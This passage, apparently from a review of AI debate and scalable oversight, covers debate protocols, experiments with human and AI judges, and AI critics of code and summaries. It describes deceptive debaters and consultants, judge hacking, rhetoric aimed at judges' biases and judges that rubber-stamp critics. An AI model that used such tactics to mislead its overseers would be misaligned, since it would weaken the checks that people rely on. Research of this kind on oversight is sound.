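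An honest prover must also be able to answer all its own subclaims, and its argument must be stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρ*ε of being wrong. Here *ρ* is a fixed number, and a smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument. For example, if the claim is that most studies of a drug show that it works, and two thirds of them do, the claim fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are flawed, which gives *ρ* = 4. A proof that fails if any one of its 100 steps fails has *ρ* = 100.

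Without stability, a dishonest estimator could give each step of a sound 100-step proof a 99% chance of being true and the conclusion a 0% chance. The honest prover could then show only that the estimator was off by one percentage point on each step. The protocol cannot distinguish this proof from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both, which is safe but means some correct answers lose. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors suggest that a computer proof checker could instead handle mathematical claims, which often depend on every step.

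If both conditions hold on nearly all questions, a prover that does as well as it can against a well-adapted estimator answers nearly all questions correctly. But this guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and the reward in a single debate is only loosely related to who was right. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. It constructs one using the true answers, so whether ordinary training would find such an estimator is an open question. An early version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly and had to be corrected.

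Prover-estimator debate uses selection for the answer and combination for the reward. The answer is always the prover's own, unchanged. The reward is a sum of terms that depend on the prover's choices, the estimator's probabilities and the judge's final check. Because the protocol never averages the two systems' outputs into an answer, an estimator that gives false probabilities can distort the prover's training but can't insert anything into the answer.

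### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems with a simpler protocol that needs no probability estimates. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The challenger then calculates *ρ* for this argument, and the prover loses at once if *ρ* exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches one that the judge can check directly.

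Suppose the prover says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim and that a majority is enough. If most of the 99 papers don't really support the claim, at least 17 of those 66 don't, so a random pick finds one of them more than a quarter of the time, even if the challenger doesn't know which ones they are. If the prover had said 50 of 99, a single such paper could change the result, and the challenger could still object that the argument is too fragile.

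With *d* levels of subclaims, one debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup>. For *ρ* = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64. An honest prover with a suitable argument never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject the claim after a single loss. 293 debates, each with one human judgment, are enough to catch a false claim with 99% probability. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims at each of the three levels, checking every subclaim at the lowest level would take 970,299 judgments.

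This guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate has neither property. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that can only ask people questions and read their answers can use substantially fewer human judgments on such arguments. To do better, a protocol would need a further assumption about how people judge.

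### When the judge makes mistakes

Both protocols assume that the judge's final check is correct, and narrowing the dispute to one claim makes the outcome depend on that check. If the judge in the example above errs at random in 1% of final checks, an honest prover survives all 293 debates only about 5% of the time. Counting losses instead of rejecting the prover after the first loss would help, since a dishonest prover would lose at least 2.5% of the debates and an honest one only 1%, but telling those rates apart would take more debates.

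Repeating a debate does not remove a judge's systematic errors. If a judge always gets a certain kind of claim wrong, a dishonest debater can steer every debate toward claims of that kind. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and co-authors showed in 2026 that systematic errors could allow dishonest debaters to win and that a diverse jury may reduce the risk. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that rhetoric aimed at judges' biases can shift their verdicts. The experimenters used only debates in which that rhetoric had already swayed an AI judge, so the effect in ordinary debates may be smaller.

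*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a partial defence against judge errors. It covers the case where the judge is wrong on at most a small share of questions, but nobody knows which. The protocol lets the challenger overrule the judge on any set of questions up to that share. If both sides have unlimited computing power, the prover can then win only with an argument that would hold up whichever questions the judge got wrong, up to that share.

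The difficulty is deciding which questions to count when measuring the share the judge gets wrong. A judge might be wrong on one in a thousand of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters could learn to end their debates on strange questions, most of which the judge might get wrong. Developers can see which questions their trained debaters reach, but they still have to assume a limit on the judge's errors on those questions. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore lists good human input as a separate requirement, in addition to a solution to obfuscated arguments and guarantees that training explores enough strategies.

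### What a merged answer would need

All of these guarantees apply to a claim that one side states in full before the other attacks it. A merged answer, such as the plan that combined rifampicin with prednisone, often does not exist until the attacks are over. In that case none of the guarantees cover it, even if the judge has confirmed each part separately.

A protocol could get around this by starting a new debate with the merged plan as its claim. The prover would have to break the plan into subclaims that together imply it is right, including one that the parts are compatible. A challenger that gains from finding faults would then attack the whole plan. For a treatment plan with three essential subclaims, *ρ* is only 3. For a research summary that merges 100 claims and fails if any is false, *ρ* is 100, so sampling claims at random saves no work over checking them all.

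A merged answer might also be checked without an opponent. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi design proofs in which a single prover convinces a judge about a computation that consults human judgment. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the computation must be fixed in advance, and it must either tolerate errors in a small share of the human answers or use answers that follow a simple algebraic pattern. A model that merges texts freely does not meet the first condition.

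Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider a person who questions one AI system about one fixed claim. The person accepts the claim after enough successful checks and rejects it after the first failure. If each check has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, no matter how the system responds, then the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen limit.

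One example is a conference schedule that is supposed to have no conflicts. If the schedule has *J* requirements and breaks one, a randomly chosen check finds the problem with probability 1/*J*. When the list is long, a 95% chance of finding it takes about 3*J* random checks, so the organiser would do better to check every requirement once. Random checks save work only when a false answer must contain many errors. Each extra check also gives a correct answer another chance to be wrongly rejected. If the organiser wrongly fails a sound requirement 1% of the time, a flawless schedule passes 60 checks in a row only about 55% of the time.

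## Experiments in which a judge picks between two debaters

In debates with formal guarantees, the judge has to check only one small claim. Experiments have mostly tested a looser form, in which the judge reads the whole exchange and picks the answer that seems better supported. One debater always defends a wrong answer, so the deceptive debater wins whenever the judge makes a mistake.

### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

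The first attempts were in 2022, when Parrish and co-authors had people debate questions from QuALITY, a collection of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. They tried one turn per side and then two. Kenton and colleagues report that neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues used the same collection but let the judge ask questions and decide when to stop. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The stories were science fiction and averaged about 28,000 characters. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. General knowledge was little help with fiction, and in 91% of debates the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

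Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a narrowly significant difference (p = 0.04). The debates were shorter and showed the judge only 3.5% of the story on average. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent would have had a strong reason to quote that evidence. When a debate ended in a mistake, the most common problem was that the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, which more skilled debaters might do less often.

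The same researchers found no benefit when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. GPT-4 argued poorly for wrong answers, and judges chose the right answer more often when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong one (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did find a benefit with AI debaters, after making them more persuasive. Their debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that could not read the story picked the one most likely to convince the judge. The table compares their results with those of Michael and colleagues (2023).

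| Debaters and judges | Debate | Consultancy | Judge alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human debaters, human judges (2023) | 84% | 74% | – |
| GPT-4 debaters, human judges (2023) | 78% | 80% | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo debaters, human judges (2024) | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo debaters, AI judges (2024) | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament among 20 debaters of different strengths. More persuasive debaters had a bigger advantage when arguing for the right answer, and they made the judge more accurate. More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made the judge wrong more often. The researchers caution that all these models had been trained in ways that favour honesty, so a model with its own reasons to deceive might argue differently.

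Choosing the best of 16 arguments only approximates training. Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, by having it debate copies of itself and rewarding speeches that raised the judge's confidence. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the training never used the right answers. Training a consultant the same way brought no clear improvement. After training, the debater quoted almost twice as much of the story, while the consultant quoted less and reused nearly all the quotes in its second speech from its first. The debater's gains also carried over to a judge it had not trained with, but the consultant's did so much less reliably. This would be expected if the consultant had learned one judge's quirks, an early form of judge hacking.

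### How much rebuttal adds

The same experiment offers a rare direct comparison between averaging and picking a winner. Arnesen and colleagues tested four ways of presenting the arguments to the judge:

| What the judge hears | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Each side in a separate session, with the two results averaged | 72% |
| Both sides together, though neither has seen the other's speeches | 75% |
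| A debate, in which each side can reply to the other | 77% |

Hearing the second side adds 4 points even if the judge never compares the two cases directly. Showing the judge both cases at once adds 3 more. The last 2 points could come from rebuttal or from training, because the models in the debate were trained to debate, while those in the other three rows were trained as consultants.

Other results suggest that AI debaters gain little from rebuttal. Debates with one turn per side, which allow no reply, were as accurate as debates with two. Kenton and colleagues saw no significant change when they cut debates from three rounds to one, and the AI judges in the experiments by Khan and colleagues performed best after one or two rounds. Rebuttal may matter more when the debaters are skilled people. In a quarter of the human debates that ended in a mistake, the judge had stopped after the first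 round, before either side could answer the other.

These experiments barely test the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They show that a judge benefits from seeing the evidence for both answers side by side, and any protocol that presents both cases together could provide that benefit.

### Why hidden passages favour debate

When the judge cannot read the story, any genuine quotation is new information. The software also verifies each quotation, so the honest debater can often produce evidence that the liar cannot match. Khan and colleagues tested this by changing what the debaters could say. AI judges became less accurate when debaters could argue but not use verified quotations. The researchers point out that a debater could then invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. Judges became more accurate when debaters could only quote and not argue, so free-form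 argument helped the deceptive side more than the honest one.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. The other six included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. In those six, the judge had the same information as the debaters, so it was at a disadvantage only if it was a weaker model. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three less capable ones.

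On the tasks with a hidden article, debate made every judge but the weakest more accurate than answering alone. All of them did better still when they simply received the article. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, the results were mixed:

- GPT-3.5 did slightly better with a debate than alone.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone.
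- Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as the debaters, also did better alone.

A persuasive liar can lower the accuracy of a judge who can partly work out the answer, but has little room to lower that of a judge who starts from 50%. The researchers suggest another possible reason: developers train and test models far more on answering questions than on judging arguments. If so, training the judges could help.

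The clinic example is closer to the tasks in which nothing is hidden from the judge. Everyone can read the biopsy report and the sputum test, but the doctor lacks the skill to interpret them. The gains from debates about hidden stories are therefore weak evidence for how debate would work in the clinic.

### A consultant who lies half the time

Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but Kenton and colleagues describe consultancy as probably a weak baseline. The consultant lies half the time, so a judge that always believes the consultant scores only 50%, and AI judges tend to agree with what they are told. According to Arnesen and colleagues, the AI judge used by Khan's team sided with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. A judge that agrees this often cannot be more than 60% accurate, even if it disagrees only with consultants who are lying. A debate judge cannot agree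 with both sides, which removes this problem and explains part of debate's large lead with AI judges.

Most real advisers are right more than half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it prefers. As consultant, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 88% of the questions about an article hidden from the judge, so a judge that always trusted it would have been 88% accurate on those questions. Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it prefers and the other has to oppose it. Open consultancy led to more accurate judgments on the hidden-article questions. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both formats.

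With the debate, the judge noticed far more often when the stronger model had chosen the wrong answer, but it also rejected somewhat more right answers. Overall accuracy can hide this difference because the stronger model gets most questions right. An overseer worried about deception would care most about the questions it gets wrong.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with a model that was usually right. In the study, 192 people answered difficult questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. Everyone could chat with a GPT-3.5 model, and half also read a one-turn debate in which the model argued for each answer. People were right 73% of the time with the debates and 69% without them, but the model alone scored 75%. Someone who always accepted its answer would have done at least as well as the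 people who read the debates. That would provide no oversight, and the debates were too short for rebuttals, but the result shows how hard it can be for a judge to improve on the accuracy of a fairly reliable model.

### Judges who start with a wrong belief

Most real judges already have an opinion to defend, unlike people judging a debate about a hidden story. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct a judge's existing belief, using 100 questions on ten scientific and technological topics, with no hidden text. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example about whether anyone has built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific ones, for example about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded exploratory research. They answered again after reading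 a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

The researchers analysed answers from 507 people, divided among five versions of the experiment. Roughly half started with the wrong general belief. In the basic version, 92 people answered the same specific question before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Another 80 people questioned a single consultant. Their accuracy did not change significantly (51.25% before, 48.75% after), but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

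The two groups started with different shares of right answers, so the number of people who switched is more informative than final accuracy alone. Of the 54 people who were wrong before the debate, 19 switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one. Consultants moved people about equally in both directions, with 16 of the 39 who were wrong and 18 of the 41 who were right switching. Debate therefore seems to have moved people mainly toward the right answer, which is what an overseer would want.

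Even so, people were right only 57.6% of the time after the debate. With 92 people, that is not clearly better than a coin toss, and the nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could also be chance. People who had started with the wrong general belief were right only 44% of the time after the debate, up from 20%. To test whether the correction extended to other aspects of the topic, Carro and colleagues asked 89 people about a different one after the debate. These people were right 58.4% of the time, again not significantly better than chance.

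The next table shows how accurate the AI judges were when the experimenters did not give them a starting belief. All of them were more accurate than the people before the debates, and all but Gemma 3 4B still were afterward, but most did not become more accurate. Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 4B were statistically significant.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---:|---:|
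| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

These models probably knew most of the facts from their training data, so they had little to learn from the debates. To create judges that started out wrong, the researchers instructed models to hold a false general belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% after the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from the false perspective and to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons. A model that kept the wrong answer may only have been following the first instruction.

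The study's title, which says that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate, is a fair summary of the average result. But results vary widely between models, and a judge that starts at 93% has little to correct. Debate also made some judges worse, which is more worrying for automated oversight. If such a judge's verdicts set the reward in training, the debates would add errors that the judge would not have made alone.

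### Several judges, one debater's answer

An overseer can also have several judges vote, which is still selection. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. The majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. With each vote weighted by the person's confidence, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it, the best result for human judges in the study.

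Most of that improvement came from reading the debate. In the conditions that supplied these groups, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate. If three such people made independent errors, a majority would be right about 63% of the time, almost exactly what the researchers found. Voting thus added about 4 points, and weighting by confidence perhaps another 3.

Combining judgments helps more when the individual judges are more accurate. When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six human judgments of the same question, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Asking an AI judge three times and taking the majority added about 4 percentage points in debates. In consultancies, where the judge hears only one side, repeated votes slightly lowered the AI judge's accuracy; repeated voting does not correct a mistake the judge makes consistently, such as believing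 a dishonest consultant.

In the study by Carro and colleagues, discussing the debate with other people did not make judges more accurate. After 127 people talked in small groups for three to ten minutes, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, although their confidence rose. Accuracy among people who deliberated with two AI models instead rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

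Discussion could make panels of AI judges less accurate. The researchers built panels of three or seven judges and instructed some members to hold the true general belief and the others the false one. Either belief could have the majority, always by one member. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the loss came from panels where the majority had started with the true belief. Accuracy on those panels dropped from 92.6% to 81.9%.

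When the panel had to agree, members in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority. When no consensus was required, minority members who were right switched more often than those who were wrong. Seven-judge panels drawn from a pool of five models did better, and discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers also gave each of these judges a demographic persona, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models alone.

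Increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference under any of the rules, as one would expect if copies of one model mostly share their errors. The researchers did not test voting among different models, which theory suggests would be more promising.

### What a forced choice hides

Known biases in judges affect verdicts and stated probabilities differently. For example, AI judges often favour whichever answer appears in a certain position. Suppose a judge would give the right answer a probability of 55% without this bias, but adds 10 points to whichever answer comes first. If the right answer comes second, the judge gives it 45% and, if forced to choose, picks the liar. With the order swapped, the judge gives it 65% and picks the honest debater. The two probabilities average 55%, which favours the right answer, whereas the two verdicts tie.

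Judging both orders may not be worthwhile. Kenton and colleagues found that it did not improve average accuracy and concluded that randomising the order was enough. Over many debates, randomising keeps the order from favouring either debater, although the order can still decide an individual case. The judge's probabilities do not always reveal this effect. Khan and colleagues found cases where GPT-4-Turbo reversed its decision after the order was swapped and was still more than 98% confident.

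Swapping the debaters' positions does not correct for a judge's bias toward longer arguments, because an argument is the same length in either position. When Khan and colleagues let debaters write 300 words instead of 100, the AI judge rated the debaters as more persuasive, so the researchers imposed strict word limits. Without a limit, a debater trained to win could learn to write more instead of arguing better.

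When a judge has to pick one side, a prior belief can hide the effect of a good argument. If a debate raises the judge's probability for the right answer from 20% to 45%, the judge still picks the wrong answer, but a stated probability shows the shift.

All this depends on whether the judges' probabilities are well calibrated. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. A judge who reports 50% at the start and immediately stops scores −1. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, but judges of human consultancies averaged −1.24, even though they picked the right answer 74% of the time. Without the length penalty, the consultancy judges' average would still have been close to −1.

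Overconfidence can produce such a result. A judge who is right 74% of the time scores about −0.83 before any penalty when always reporting 74%, but about −1.18 when always reporting 95%, because each confident mistake lowers the score so much. In consultancy, the judges' choices were useful, but their stated probabilities were on average no more informative than a coin toss.

Debate seems to make human confidence more trustworthy. The human judges in the experiments by Khan and colleagues were, if anything, underconfident after debates. Excluding judgments below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy on those to 94%. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, the same threshold also raised accuracy, from 61% to 74%. AI judges are usually overconfident, and Arnesen and colleagues had to train theirs on human judgments before its probabilities were good enough to use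 as a reward.

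## Critique followed by a verdict or a revision

In proposer-critic debate, the judge considers only one answer. After the critique, the judge can give a verdict by accepting or rejecting that answer, which is a form of selection. Or a model can revise the answer to address the criticism, which combines the proposer's work with the critic's objections.

Suppose a system writes treatment plans for 100 patients, and 80 of the plans are right. A critic objects to 15 of the 20 wrong plans and 10 of the 80 right ones. If a doctor rejects every plan the critic objects to, 75 plans remain and 93% of them are right, but 25 patients have no plan. If the system instead revises those 25 plans, correcting 8 wrong ones and making 4 right ones wrong, every patient has a plan and 84% of the plans are right. Whether rejecting or revising is better depends on how much worse a wrong plan is than no plan.

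A revision also gives the critic more influence than a verdict does. A critic who misleads the doctor before a verdict can get a right plan rejected or a wrong one accepted, while a critic who does so before a revision can also shape what the new plan says.

### Critics that help people find flaws

In the first large tests of AI critics, people received the critiques. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI language models to imitate human-written critiques of short summaries. Other people then looked for flaws in new summaries, either without help or with eight critiques from the model. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted and tried to hide.

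People with the model's help wrote about 50% more critiques and found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people working alone. The writers of the misleading summaries then checked the critiques, in case people had been accepting bad suggestions from the model. They considered 71% of the critiques valid when the model had helped and 73% when it had not, so the extra critiques were about as good as the others.

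Saunders and colleagues also compared models' ability to detect flawed answers with their ability to explain the flaws. Larger models were better critics, but their ability to explain flaws showed no clear sign of catching up with their ability to detect them. A model may therefore detect a flaw without describing it in its critique, so a judge should not treat a lack of criticism as proof that an answer is right.

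Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to computer code and trained a critic with RLHF. To get difficult errors in known locations, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code. Contractors then rated critiques of the code without knowing who had written them. On code with naturally occurring errors, they preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model also caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example.

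But the critic also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. The two results are connected, because a critique with more claims is more likely to include both a real bug and a false one. McAleese and colleagues built a search method that could favour longer or shorter critiques, which let them trade missed bugs against false ones. They did not know which balance would be best for training.

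Pairing a person with the critic improved the trade-off between thoroughness and invented bugs. Contractors received the model's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Their critiques were about as thorough as the model's own and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than critiques by people alone. The contractors mostly filtered the model's comments, often keeping them unchanged or deleting them, and seldom added new ones. Filtering is feasible when a reviewer can run the code to see whether a bug is real, but a doctor may have no equally quick way to check an objection to a diagnosis.

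The researchers also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training examples, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic claimed to find a problem, a second rater who read the critique agreed that there was a serious one 24% of the time. Without critiques, second raters marked down "flawless" answers that heavily only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24% figure covers only answers the critic had objected to. Even so, it shows that a single human check can miss many errors.

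### Revising or trying again

A critique can also guide a rewrite. Saunders and colleagues had models use critiques to revise their own summaries, and compared this with revising without a critique and with picking the best of eight new summaries. Revising with a critique appeared to beat revising without one only if the model first picked the best of several critiques. With roughly equal compute, critique and revision did about as well as picking the best of eight new summaries. Picking the best of several revisions made without critiques may have been better still. Small models gained little or nothing from revising.

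Methods should be compared at equal compute because more compute usually helps however a model uses it. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers a question, then criticises and rewrites its answer three times. This takes seven calls, so the fair comparison is with a majority vote over seven independent attempts. In models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, two well-known self-criticism methods did worse than majority voting at equal compute. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise reports that independent attempts beat successive revisions on 30 competition mathematics questions. When models did revise, the instruction "Please re-answer" worked better than asking them to improve the answer based on the problems they had found.

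*Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) summarises earlier work in which self-correction often failed to improve reasoning unless the model received outside feedback, such as the result of running its code. This is likely because a model criticising itself has no new information.

Other experiments favour revision. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that successive refinement beat independent attempts with the same amount of computing in three families of open models, without extra training. In *PAG* (2025), researchers trained a small model to check and revise its own mathematical solutions. A majority vote among eight solutions, each revised once, beat a vote among independent solutions that took four times as much computing. The method therefore combines revision with selection. Whether revision beats a fresh attempt seems to depend on the model, its training and the procedure, and nobody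 has found a general rule.

An evaluator cannot pick a right answer that is missing from the candidates, as *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out. In one test of 200 tasks in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a trained critic came close to this limit. The candidates included a right answer on 44.0% of tasks, and the critic picked one on 42.5%, compared with 33.5% for a simpler rule. A better critic could therefore have added at most 1.5 percentage points, and the remaining 56% of tasks needed new or revised answers.

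Critiques can also help when the right answer is in the minority. In *RTLC -- Research, Teach-to-Learn, Critique* (2026), a model produced several verdicts on the same question, criticised them all and then wrote a final one. The final verdict differed from the majority vote on 24 questions, and the final verdict was right on 18 of them.

Selection has a practical advantage in training. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) notes that researchers can check a fixed set of candidates once, in advance, whereas every newly written answer needs a new check. This matters in oversight, where checks are the scarce resource.

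These experiments mostly test whether a model can improve its answers. McAleese and colleagues distinguish that aim from scalable oversight, whose goal is to improve the judge's assessment of an answer. A revision can improve an answer without helping the judge tell whether it is right.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested critique followed by a verdict, with weaker AI models as judges. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution, so the critic had no hidden text to reveal. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 logic puzzles, in which a model must infer a rule from example grids and fill in a new grid. They mainly compared this protocol with open consultancy, in which the judge heard only the proposer's defence of its solution.

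Debate raised macro-F1 by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 percentage points on three of the five debater-judge pairings and had no significant effect on the other two. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added three pairings on mathematics in June. The table shows the judge's macro-F1 on all eight.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Solution and defence | Solution and first critique | Full debate |
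|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
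| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

In the three pairings that improved in the original experiment, judges endorsed wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 points less often with a critic and rejected right ones about as often as before. This pattern is useful for training, where wrong endorsements do more harm than wrong rejections. However, the gain depends partly on the prompt. When the researchers gave the Qwen judge a simpler prompt on the coding tasks, its gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

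In mathematics, the measured benefit of debate depended heavily on the baseline. With the gpt-oss models, debate beat consultancy by about 6 points, but the judge did just as well when it saw only the solution. The proposer's defence had misled the judge in consultancy, and debate only restored the accuracy that this had lost. Debate beat both baselines only with the stronger Qwen pairing.

Elasky and colleagues describe a coding example in which the critic changed the verdict. The task was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program treated a request as impossible only if *s* was below *n*. Without a critic, the judge tried the supplied examples and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and offered a test case with *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, where the total must be at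 least 5. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, checked the case and rejected the program. It had to verify only one small claim rather than solve the whole problem, much as in the formal debates that end with a single check.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if two conditions hold. First, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In all five original pairings, the critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them, but two pairings did not improve, so that advantage alone is not enough. In those two, the critic's macro-F1 was almost the same as that of a judge that saw only the solution, so the judge had little to learn from the critic.

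Second, the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Among the reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict, the three judges that improved did their own checking in 91% to 100% of debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the weaker Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. In one case, the critic correctly told the gpt-oss judge that a program failed when *n* = 0. The judge dismissed the objection after writing out a table of checks that included *n* = 0 but relied on a line of code that did not exist.

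Both conditions held on three pairings and both failed on two, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The three successful pairings were also the most capable. The researchers describe the conditions as a hypothesis that fits their results, and recommend measuring both on a small set of questions with known answers before relying on a critic.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. On the three pairings that improved, judges who saw only the critic's first message agreed with judges who saw the full debate on 94% to 99% of verdicts. On the coding tasks, using a second independent consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap with debate, so debate's advantage there did not come simply from using more compute.

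### Checking or rubber-stamping

A judge that appears to check the critic may still follow it. On the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's. For the stronger Qwen pairing, the June post reports that the judge's recall (the share of correct solutions it accepted) was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is probably because the questions critics get wrong are harder. Elasky and colleagues still suspect that the judge was often "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion, despite instructions to check for itself.

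This would be harmless if the critic were reliable but dangerous if it were deceptive. The critics in these experiments were free to agree with the proposer, and nobody told them to lie. A commenter on the post objected that the design was closer to a grader with extra help than to adversarial debate, which is what oversight research needs to test. The results show that a weaker judge can benefit from a better critic's honest opinion, but they provide much less evidence about whether the judge could resist a dishonest one.

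The same commenter questioned the use of macro-F1, which tends to favour judges who accept and reject equally often. If half of all solutions are right, a judge who accepts 50% at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges more likely to accept, so debate could look better for this reason alone. Elasky and colleagues replied that this effect would explain only about one point of the 14-point gain on the coding tasks with the stronger Qwen models. Plain accuracy also rose on the three pairings, by 7.6 to 10.9 points.

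### Training against a critic

Those verdicts only labelled answers. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study that used verdicts as rewards over a long training run. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The judge could solve about 67% of competition-style mathematics problems by itself. The proposer began slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

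The proposer's reward was the fraction of eight judge votes it won, and the critic's reward was the remaining fraction. During debate training, the researchers used the true answers only to measure progress. They compared debate with training in which the judge saw the solution without a critique, and with training that rewarded correct answers directly.

| Source of the reward | Proposer's peak accuracy |
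|---|---:|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a judge instead of true answers. The gain was only 2.1 percentage points, based on three training runs without a critic and four with one. The researchers acknowledge that their statistical method overstates how certain the difference is, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

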